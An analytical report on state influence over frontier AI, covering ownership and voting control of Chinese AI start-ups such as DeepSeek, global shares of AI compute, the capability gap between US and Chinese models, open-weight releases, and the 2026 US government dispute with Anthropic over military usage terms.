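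This figure measures Korrun's share of DeepSeek's value, but not Korrun's voting power. In a limited partnership, the investors share the profits, but a managing partner, who may have invested almost nothing, decides how to vote all the shares the partnership owns. An investor can therefore have a large look-through stake and no votes.

### Five Chinese start-ups

WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) applies this method to five independent Chinese developers, using records from August 6, 2026. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in finding hidden state owners, but it distinguishes its own calculations from figures that companies published.

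| Developer | Who has control | State share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, with an 81.6% look-through interest | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, divided among 18 government bodies |
| MiniMax | Co-founder Yan Junjie, with 22.7% of the shares in July 2026 and 72.1% of the votes at the January listing | No figure |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders who act together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
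| StepFun | Unclear until a new register is available | Several state investors, but no percentage yet |

Moonshot's state owners are the hardest to identify. None of the 18 government bodies with stakes in it is among its 13 direct shareholders, and WireScreen found them only by tracing funds and partnerships. The national pension fund has the largest stake, at 7.4%. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, and 13 of the other 16 have 0.6% or less each. WireScreen lists the stakes of state enterprises (4.5%) and government investment funds (3.6%) separately and does not add them to the total.

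These bodies probably do not act as a single shareholder. A pension fund wants good returns, while the city government of Yangzhou, which holds 1%, may care more about local jobs. They also invested through funds, whose managers normally cast the votes. The Party could tell them all to pursue the same goal, but they would still lose an ordinary vote to a founder with 51.8%.

A look-through calculation would show that governments own parts of American companies too. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and several US state pension funds own shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, but people don't generally conclude that Norway or California controls Google. The 18.1% government share calculated for Moonshot is much larger than these holdings, but the largest part of it is the same kind of investment.

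Other technology companies are at least equally important investors. Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, although both build competing models. Alibaba was MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6%.

Except for MiniMax, WireScreen's percentages cover only a developer's Chinese operating company, not the whole group. Several of these groups had a Cayman Islands parent company, in which venture investors and founders held shares that do not appear in Chinese records. The state's share of the whole Moonshot group could therefore be quite different from 18.1%. WireScreen also left out Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent, which are much bigger than the start-ups.

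### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek is a good test of whether state money brings state control, because it took no outside money until 2026 and then raised a great deal within months. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had funded it with profits from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In April he had an 84.29% interest in the company and 100% of the votes, according to 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％*.

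DeepSeek's first funding round closed in June. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*, a Wall Street Journal story, reports that Liang contributed about $3 billion, more than any other investor. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the government set up in 2025, had at one point planned to lead the round but put in about $150 million.

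Most outside investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Only the national AI fund could buy shares in DeepSeek itself, with votes and no ban on selling. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* describes these terms, relying on The Information's reporting.

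A stake of 0.28% cannot decide a vote, but Chinese company law lets any direct shareholder in a company of DeepSeek's type ask to inspect its accounts. The state fund also got better terms than Tencent, which invested about ten times as much. This suggests that DeepSeek either wanted to please the government or could not easily refuse it.

The second round was twice as large. According to the summary in 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), and state-owned investors supplied 27% of it, up from 2% of the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom, the investment banks CICC and Citic Securities, and the insurer China Life. Most of the figures originally come from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which is based on deal details the outlet obtained. Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of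 potential IPO* credits Bloomberg and the magazine Caijing with earlier reports of the round.

DeepSeek has not confirmed these amounts, but a company filing in November makes it possible to check the 27%. The filing names 31 new investors in Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership for the second round. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) lists their shares of the partnership. Those linked to China Mobile, Citic Securities, China Life, China Telecom, CICC and the state-backed chipmaker SMIC add up to about 26%. Adding the national AI fund's investment of 1 billion yuan brings the total to roughly 27% of the round.

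Hangzhou Chengyan owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026). State-owned investors in the two rounds therefore have a claim on only about 5% of the company's value (26% of 17.265%, plus the national fund's own shares), not 27%. The figure is somewhat higher if private funds that invested in DeepSeek also manage state money.

The state's share of the votes is smaller still. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) points out that the managing partner of the partnerships from both rounds is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang. Hangzhou Chengce's investment makes up only 0.0001% of Hangzhou Chengyan, but it controls all the votes from that partnership's 17.265% stake. *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (IT之家, 2026) puts Liang's remaining economic interest at about 67.42%, so he would have a majority even without this arrangement.

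The national AI fund seems to have bought its new shares directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 3.47 million yuan in the second round, of which Hangzhou Chengyan's stake accounts for about 3.44 million. The remainder is 0.16% of the company, almost exactly what 1 billion yuan would buy at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. If the fund bought those shares and kept its earlier ones, it has about 0.4% of the votes, and Liang controls nearly all the rest.

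Liang could impose these terms because investors were competing to invest. 杨's sources said that DeepSeek screened investors, rejected at least one that several funds wanted to bring along, and told others that the conditions were not negotiable. One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure, but the others accepted having no votes.

DeepSeek now plans to list its shares in Shanghai, which will require approval from the stock exchange and the securities regulator. Until it gets that approval, officials will have leverage over DeepSeek whether or not the state owns any of its shares.

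### Golden shares

A golden share gives the state the influence that DeepSeek's state investors lack. *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics* (von Carnap, 2025) traces the idea to Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to keep a veto in companies it was privatising. In China, the state or a fund it controls buys a small stake, often 1%, and receives rights that an ordinary shareholder of that size would not have.

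*China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), by Sayari, a company that sells corporate records, describes several cases at internet companies. In April 2021 a fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, bought 1% of Beijing Douyin Information Service, a ByteDance subsidiary. The subsidiary then appointed Wu Shugang, who had long worked for the regulator, to its board. Its charter gave him a say over business strategy, investment plans, mergers and the distribution of profits, and a vote on the top three executives and their pay.

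In January 2023 another of the regulator's funds bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou. Sayari describes the purchase as a way to tighten control over content on Youku, a video service, and UCWeb, a web browser. Tencent, Sina Weibo and the video platform Kuaishou have similar state shareholders in their subsidiaries. These shareholders' rights may vary between companies. Kuaishou has said that its state shareholder cannot veto the company's decisions.

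US politicians have treated the ByteDance stake as proof of Party control. The Wire China reported that Representative Dan Crenshaw cited it at a congressional hearing in March 2023, just after TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told the hearing that the Party did not control TikTok. The stake is in a Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, not its Cayman Islands parent company, so it does not give the state a vote on the whole group. But a director with a say over the strategy of the subsidiary, formerly called Beijing ByteDance Technology, could learn a great deal about the group's plans.

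Golden shares remain more relevant to media than to frontier AI. Von Carnap writes that analysts believe few exist, mostly at companies with a lot of influence over data and content. None of the five start-ups in WireScreen's report is on his list of confirmed cases.

Cost would not stop the government from extending the golden-share system. At the reported valuation, 1% of DeepSeek would cost about 6 billion yuan, and China Mobile alone invested about 8 billion in the second round. The state has already spent several times the price of a golden share on DeepSeek, but it has not received the rights that a golden share carries.

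### Party committees in practice

Most large Chinese companies also have the Party organisations that the law requires. Von Carnap cites an official count of 1.6 million in private companies in 2023 and expert estimates that nearly every technology company has one. By 2018 Alibaba had about 200, with more than 7,000 members.

Their work ranges from teaching political classes for staff to checking whether the company follows the rules. Some help the company get state funding, and some give officials a way to influence executives. A committee that includes senior managers can have a great deal of influence even without a formal vote, because those managers have to consider their standing in the Party as well as the company's profits.

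The number of committees is weak evidence of how often this happens. If nearly every technology company has one, having a committee cannot explain why some companies cooperate with officials more than others. Personal Party membership varies more. WireScreen used a 2025 list of 52 leading people in Chinese AI, only seven of whom were Party members. The seven were officials, heads of laboratories and one chief executive. Most of the people who run China's AI companies are therefore not under Party discipline as individuals, though the Party has other ways to put pressure on them.

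### State venture funds

The state also influences companies by choosing which ones to fund. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* describes government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries that officials want to promote. Over two decades, these funds have raised 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in commitments. Nearly a quarter of the money they invested between 2000 and 2023 went to AI-related companies.

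Private alternatives have become scarcer. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018, but only about 20% in 2023, as tensions with the United States grew. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of new commitments to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to data cited in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

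A founder who expects to need state money next year has a reason to please officials now, even if the state owns no shares in the company yet. This pressure is greatest for young companies. The most successful developers can instead raise money on the stock market or from large technology companies, which supplied about 42% of the money in DeepSeek's two rounds.

However, the state is not a single investor. Wang explains that managers of national funds often let local governments or private venture firms choose the companies. An AI start-up may therefore depend much more on officials in its own city than on the leadership in Beijing.

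Close ties to the state helped StepFun and Infinigence, a supplier of computing power, to grow, but then exposed them to a political struggle that had little to do with AI. StepFun's investors include funds that belong to the city of Shanghai and its districts. On November 24, 2026, China's anti-corruption authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party chief, who had supported both companies. Both soon suspended their plans to list in Hong Kong, according to *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026), which cites Reuters.

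### Research on state influence in Chinese companies

Peer-reviewed studies have examined state influence in much larger groups of companies, though not in frontier AI developers. In a 2007 paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Joseph Fan, T. J. Wong and Tianyu Zhang studied 790 Chinese state companies that had recently sold some shares to the public. About 27% had a chief executive who was a current or former official. Shares in those with such a chief executive returned almost 18% less than the others over the three years after listing. These companies were also more likely to appoint other officials to their boards.

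This does not prove that the officials caused the poor results, since the government may have sent them to companies that were already in trouble. The study is also about who managed the companies, not how many shares the state owned.

In a 2021 article in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt looked more directly at the Party's role. Between 2015 and 2018, the Party pressed state-owned companies to write its role into their charters. Among companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges, about 90% of those under state control did so, compared with about 6% of private ones, which were under no obligation to. A new clause in a charter may not change any business decision.

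Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu ran a field experiment, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, in which people in Chinese venture capital and private equity rated profiles of possible partners. The respondents' firms managed nearly $1 trillion. The researchers varied the profiles at random and used the ratings to introduce respondents to real partners, which gave respondents a reason to answer honestly. On average, private fund managers preferred investors without government ties, mainly because they expected political interference. The best-performing managers disliked government investors most.

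The experiment measured what managers wanted, not how government investors treated them. Its results still fit well with the behaviour of DeepSeek, whose founder could choose among investors and took state money but gave the state almost no votes. Weaker companies may have to accept more interference, so the state could end up with the most influence over the least important developers.

### Government stakes and votes in the United States

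The US government has also begun to buy shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, it had obtained a golden share in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel. That share lets the government veto decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing plants, a formal power that Beijing is not known to have over DeepSeek.

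No such stake in a leading AI developer exists yet. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares so that citizens would benefit from its growth. Kalash worries that a government with a financial interest in an AI company might be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. On this view, public ownership could give the company more influence over the government. He would therefore put any shares in a separate public fund with few or no votes.

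A 5% stake would not give the government control of OpenAI, because a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors. The foundation has this power although it owned only about 26% of the shares after a restructuring in October 2025. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose a majority of the directors. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half of the votes at Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% at Meta, because their shares carry ten votes each. Elon Musk controls most of the votes at SpaceX.

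Formal control of the leading AI developers is similar in China and the United States. Founders, or bodies they set up, usually have the decisive votes, and large technology companies supply much of the money. Chinese state investors own more of the start-ups than the US government does, but neither government could replace the head of DeepSeek or Google by voting its shares.

### Control without ownership

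Still, state shareholders may well make a company quicker to do what regulators want, though the evidence here is only one decision by two companies. In early 2026 China's securities regulator told some companies with foreign parent companies to bring their ownership back to China. The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, citing Reuters' sources, reported in April that StepFun had decided to do so partly because it had so much state money. Moonshot, with less visible state backing, had not yet decided.

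DeepSeek is a better example of how little ownership the state needs. Before the state owned any of it, the company was already helping Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers make their products better at running AI models, which is one of Beijing's main aims. It also had commercial reasons to help, because US export controls limit its access to American chips. Outsiders can't tell from its share register whether it would have done the same against its own interests.

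Share registers show who can dismiss a company's managers, who profits from its success and who may depend on state money, but not whether a founder could refuse a government order. Jack Ma disappeared from public view for three months after he criticised regulators in 2020, although the state did not own a controlling stake in Alibaba. Liang's 67% protects him from other shareholders, but not from the police, the internet regulator or the officials who will decide whether DeepSeek can list its shares.

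Share ownership and voting rights therefore give the Chinese state little control over the leading AI start-ups, and only some control over the internet companies in which it holds golden shares. Both groups may still answer to the state for reasons that don't depend on its shares.

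## Where the computing power and the best models are

Whether one government could control advanced AI depends on both its control at home and its country's share of the frontier. Researchers estimate that share by counting chips and testing models. The United States leads on both measures, but its lead in chips is much larger than its lead in models.

### Counting the chips

No government publishes a full count of AI chips, so researchers have to estimate it. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries.

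The American share rose from 60–63% between 2022 and 2024 to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures. China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average.

To add up the computing power of different chips, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide each chip's peak operations per second by those of the H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that this method ignores memory and software, which also affect how much work a chip can do.

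Smuggling is the biggest source of uncertainty about how much compute China has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute. Epoch AI used two methods. One starts with reported cases of chips being diverted from legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other is based on how many smuggled chips dealers sell inside China. Every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two methods should give similar answers, and their ranges overlap substantially.

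If the customs-based count missed all of these chips, China's true share would be closer to 15% than 10%. Other counts also fall in this range. Epoch AI's count of known computing clusters gave China 15% in May 2025 and the United States about three-quarters. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

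ChinaTalk estimated China's computing power in two independent ways. It added up the chips China could have obtained by every route, and it worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would have about 16% if the two figures describe roughly the same date. But ChinaTalk's figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk is also confident of the figure only to within an order of magnitude, so the agreement between its two methods may be partly luck.

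Even the higher estimates put China far behind the United States in AI compute. If China had 15% of the world's AI compute and Beijing could direct all of it, the US government could match this by directing about a fifth of the compute in the United States. Compute is only a rough measure of how advanced a country's models are.

### Location, ownership and reach

A government can have some power over chips located in another country. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents its Nvidia chips to a start-up in Beijing. Malaysia can close the data centre. China can give orders to the start-up but cannot seize the chips. The United States can threaten to cut off the owner's supply of new chips.

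The US government has recently used this kind of power to influence what Chinese companies can do with machines outside both the United States and China. The Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing capacity to Chinese companies, including in other Asian countries. In late November, Tom's Hardware cited a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region had spare capacity as a result. It also cited a Reuters report that Zhipu had allegedly delayed its model releases because it had less access to advanced chips.

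American reach is so wide because US companies design most of the chips. *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a summary of Oxford University research in the Croatian trade magazine Mreža, reports that US companies supplied more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators. China was the only other country with accelerators from domestic manufacturers. The Oxford researchers found data centres capable of training or running AI in only 33 countries, and only 24 of those had the kind of compute needed to train advanced models.

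Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These estimates are indirect. For Nvidia chips, Epoch AI starts from the company's statements about its largest customers, divides the sales among them using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each customer's spending on equipment. The dataset also leaves out some owners. Still, a US government that wanted to control most of the world's compute would probably have to deal with only a few American companies, though each could take it to court.

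The owners often rent their chips to others. According to Epoch, Google splits its chips between its own AI research, its other products and its cloud customers. In September 2026 Epoch began estimating how much compute five leading developers use. It concludes that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier laboratories, although their share is growing quickly. Seizing the laboratories alone would therefore probably not give a government most of the compute. If it also controlled the cloud companies, it could more than double the laboratories' capacity by taking chips away from other customers.

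### Whether China's share could grow

Huawei is China's main hope for replacing American chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and China is only starting to make it. Epoch projects that in 2028 Nvidia will still have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power out of each gigabyte, for a total of about 100 times Huawei's output.

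The data centres differ in size too. Epoch estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

China could add computing power faster by buying American chips when US policy allows it. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But as of June 2026, Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the advanced chips that US regulators had cleared for sale, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In this case, Beijing's control at home probably reduced China's share of frontier AI, at least for a while, though it may help Huawei in the long run by guaranteeing it customers.

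Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that electricity and talent, two often cited Chinese advantages, could make up for China's shortage of chips. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power is of little use to a developer without chips. Qian also cites research that followed 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions.

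Spending also favours the United States. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs projection that five American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese ones. That is a ratio of more than seven to one, close to the ratio of American to Chinese computing power added since 2022. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* nevertheless assumes that China's share of computing power will rise from around 11% to 15% by 2031, which would leave the United States with a little under 70%.

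### The gap between the best models

Most broad comparisons put Chinese models only six to nine months behind American ones, despite China having much less compute. Some tests show almost no gap.

In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 18 points on an index run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The gaps on this index were much smaller earlier in the year. The best American model led by 6 points in April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026), and Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's Kimi K3 by only 3 points in mid-July (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

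The measured gap grew sixfold in four months partly because Artificial Analysis changed its tests and partly because American companies released much better models. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed. The current version of the index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge, and penalises models for making things up, which Chinese models do more often. The tests are mostly in English, so the index could miss some of the Chinese models' strengths.

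Epoch AI instead uses its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and measures a model's lag as the time since an American model first reached the same level. From 2023, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. In the autumn, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware, which thinks the gap may since have grown to nine months. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so six or seven months equals about 7 or 8 points.

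The US government's testing centre, CAISI, reached similar conclusions. It judged GLM-5.2, from June 2026, to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. It had earlier placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The Decoder, in *China is falling behind in the AI race*, suspects the centre of having a political agenda and notes that Artificial Analysis did not find the widening gap that CAISI reported.

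On two other measures, the best American and Chinese models look almost equal. On LiveBench, a collection of automatically scored tests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in the autumn and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. Stanford HAI wrote in the same AI Index that the gap between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely".

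Stanford's conclusion rests partly on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the best American model had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*, which gives the gap as 2.7%. That percentage means very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. As in chess, only the difference d between two ratings matters, and it determines how often the higher-rated model should win:

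P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A difference of 39 points means people can be expected to prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the difference was 310 points, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Aposta em aplicações práticas leva China à dianteira da corrida global*, which means the American model could be expected to win about 86% of the time. China caught up a great deal on this measure, but people who compare two answers to an everyday question may not notice which model is better at a week of difficult research.

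The gap also varies widely by task. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 on one set of programming tasks, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 (66.4) and well ahead of GPT-6 Astra (58.2). On a set of scientific computing tasks, it scored only 38.1, against 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. A benchmark with many coding questions will therefore show a smaller gap than one with many science questions.

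Public benchmarks may also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that high scores help Chinese developers to raise money, and that many laboratories buy training data for whichever benchmarks they are behind on. American companies do this too, so it is hard to know how much it distorts the comparison. A lag of six to nine months in overall capability seems a better estimate than near-parity, because Epoch's broad index and the government's tests both point to a lag about that long. All of these comparisons cover only released models, and a company may be using a stronger one internally.

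### How much a few months matter

Chinese companies probably stay so close partly through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Heffernan describes an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in which a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation would cut that roughly in half, to 6.5 months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they made their progress this way.

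If the analysis is right, the lead depends on what American companies choose to sell, because a developer needs access to a model to distil it. If the US government made the best models secret, it might double the lead, but the companies would lose their customers and rivals would try harder to steal the weights.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast the technology improves. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. If capability, on some suitable measure, doubles once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.5 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every three months, the leader's AI is about 5 times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 128 times. If AI speeds up its own development, the ratio keeps growing.

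The record so far does not show which case applies. In the two years after September 2024, the best score on Epoch's index rose in roughly a straight line. But the index's points have no natural meaning, so steady gains on it could correspond to accelerating progress in something that matters more, such as how quickly AI can do research.

For most purposes, including the surveillance of dissidents, a lag of six months matters little. It matters more in cybersecurity, because a government with the better model might find and fix its own weaknesses before an enemy could exploit them. It is less clear how long a lead a government would need to control the frontier as a whole. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how big it needed to be, and none had a clear answer.

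### Open-weight models

On November 5, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best model. IT之家 reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running even the compressed version takes at least 18 of them. Few individuals could run it, but thousands of companies and almost any government could.

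Smaller Chinese models have spread much further. By January 2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 700 million times, and developers had built about 200,000 other models from them, according to Folha de Pernambuco.

American companies use these models mainly because they are cheap. According to Inc. Russia, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase says the company halved its AI spending after switching to Kimi and GLM. Inc. Russia also reports that the delivery company DoorDash gives some simple tasks to Kimi. The Decoder reports that Cursor built its own coding model on top of a Chinese one.

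The US government can therefore no longer deny people capable AI by restricting American models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 one day after the government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 in June. GLM-5.2 was weaker than Fable 5 but good enough for a lot of programming work, and American officials could not shut off access to it.

The Chinese government cannot recall published copies either. It has begun to require registration for exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models, but the rule does not cover weights that companies have already published. Developers have also become more cautious. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk of cyberattacks, and Moonshot left material on cyberattacks out of the training data for the open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

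Open weights would do a lot to stop a government from depriving people of existing AI, but much less to stop it from monopolising future frontier models. By Epoch's measure, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, people would keep their old copies, but these would soon be out of date. Most American replacements are small. Tom's Hardware mentions one from Thinking Machines Lab that scores 20 points on Artificial Analysis' index, the same as a small Qwen model.

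### Other countries

No country besides the United States and China has a large share of the world's compute or a developer at the frontier, but some make hardware that both need. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes. It uses machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only producer of extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment, which prints the smallest features on a chip. Most high-bandwidth memory comes from South Korea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks processors, memory and packaging separately, because a shortage of any one of them can hold up production.

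| Country | Main strengths | Main obstacles to controlling the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories | No frontier developer; depends on American customers and military support |
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines | No frontier developer; the machines contain American parts |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung, the largest makers of advanced memory | Depends on foreign processors; its own models are behind |
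| United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia | Rulers who can commit huge sums without facing an election; cheap energy | Need American chips, and US permission to buy them |
| Britain | Google DeepMind's headquarters; a respected government testing institute | An American company owns DeepMind; little compute |
| France | The developer Mistral; plentiful nuclear power | Far less money and compute than the leaders |
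| India | Many engineers and a huge number of users | Imports its chips; no model near the frontier |
| Russia | Strong state control over its main developers | Sanctions on chips; emigration of researchers; weak models |

The Gulf monarchies come closest to the political conditions that people worry about in China. A ruling family can decide to build a giant data centre, and no parliament or court will stop it. But American companies supply the chips under American licences, so the US government can set conditions on who uses them. The Russian government has even less computing power and fewer advanced models that it could take control of.

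Europe's problem is mostly scale. *Europe 2031* forecasts that the continent will have about 5% of the world's compute in 2031. Epoch found in 2025 that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputers, had only marginal roles in AI computing. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* predicts that middle powers will struggle to make credible bids for technological independence.

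Taiwan has the strongest position of the smaller countries, because it could stop nearly all production of advanced AI chips by closing TSMC's factories. But it could not use this power to decide what OpenAI trains or who may use Claude, and the chips already in American data centres would keep running for years. Closing the factories would also destroy Taiwan's most important industry and anger the United States, which it relies on for protection, so the threat is hard to believe unless Taiwan's survival is at stake. A shutdown would also hurt some countries more than others. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the supply of chips.

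The Netherlands and South Korea can likewise each withhold one component, but neither can make a finished AI chip alone, and every other country in the chain can retaliate. If several countries can each stop production, they all have some protection against being dominated, but none of them controls the whole chain.

A country that can block others' access to technology gains real control over them only if it can also offer them something with conditions attached. The United States can tell a Gulf state how to use its data centres because it can supply chips as well as withhold them. It has much less influence over companies that it cuts off. American export controls limit how many chips DeepSeek can buy, but they give Washington no say over what DeepSeek builds.

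## What the US government has done to AI companies

The US government would control more of frontier AI than any other government if it could command the American AI companies. In 2026 it tried to make Anthropic change its terms for supplying the military, and a separate order led the company to take its best models offline for almost three weeks. Officials also asked AI developers for early access to new models. These steps had very different outcomes, mainly because some stopped a company from doing something and others tried to make it act.

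### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. The Department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

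Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

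Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave partly technical reasons. He told the Defense Department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI can do. The Department held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military operations. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI service contracts allow any lawful use, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand.

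Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Department would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use, although the second implied that the military could not do without it. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

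### The orders of February and March

On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to do so. He also threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the transition.

About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and a much broader ban, which barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. For example, a company that made army boots would have had to stop using Claude to write its advertisements.

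Agencies began to comply within hours, before anyone had completed a formal legal process. The agency that runs a shared AI platform for the government suspended Claude that day, and others followed, including the Treasury and the State Department. On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under both Section 3252 of Title 10, a law on the military's most sensitive information systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

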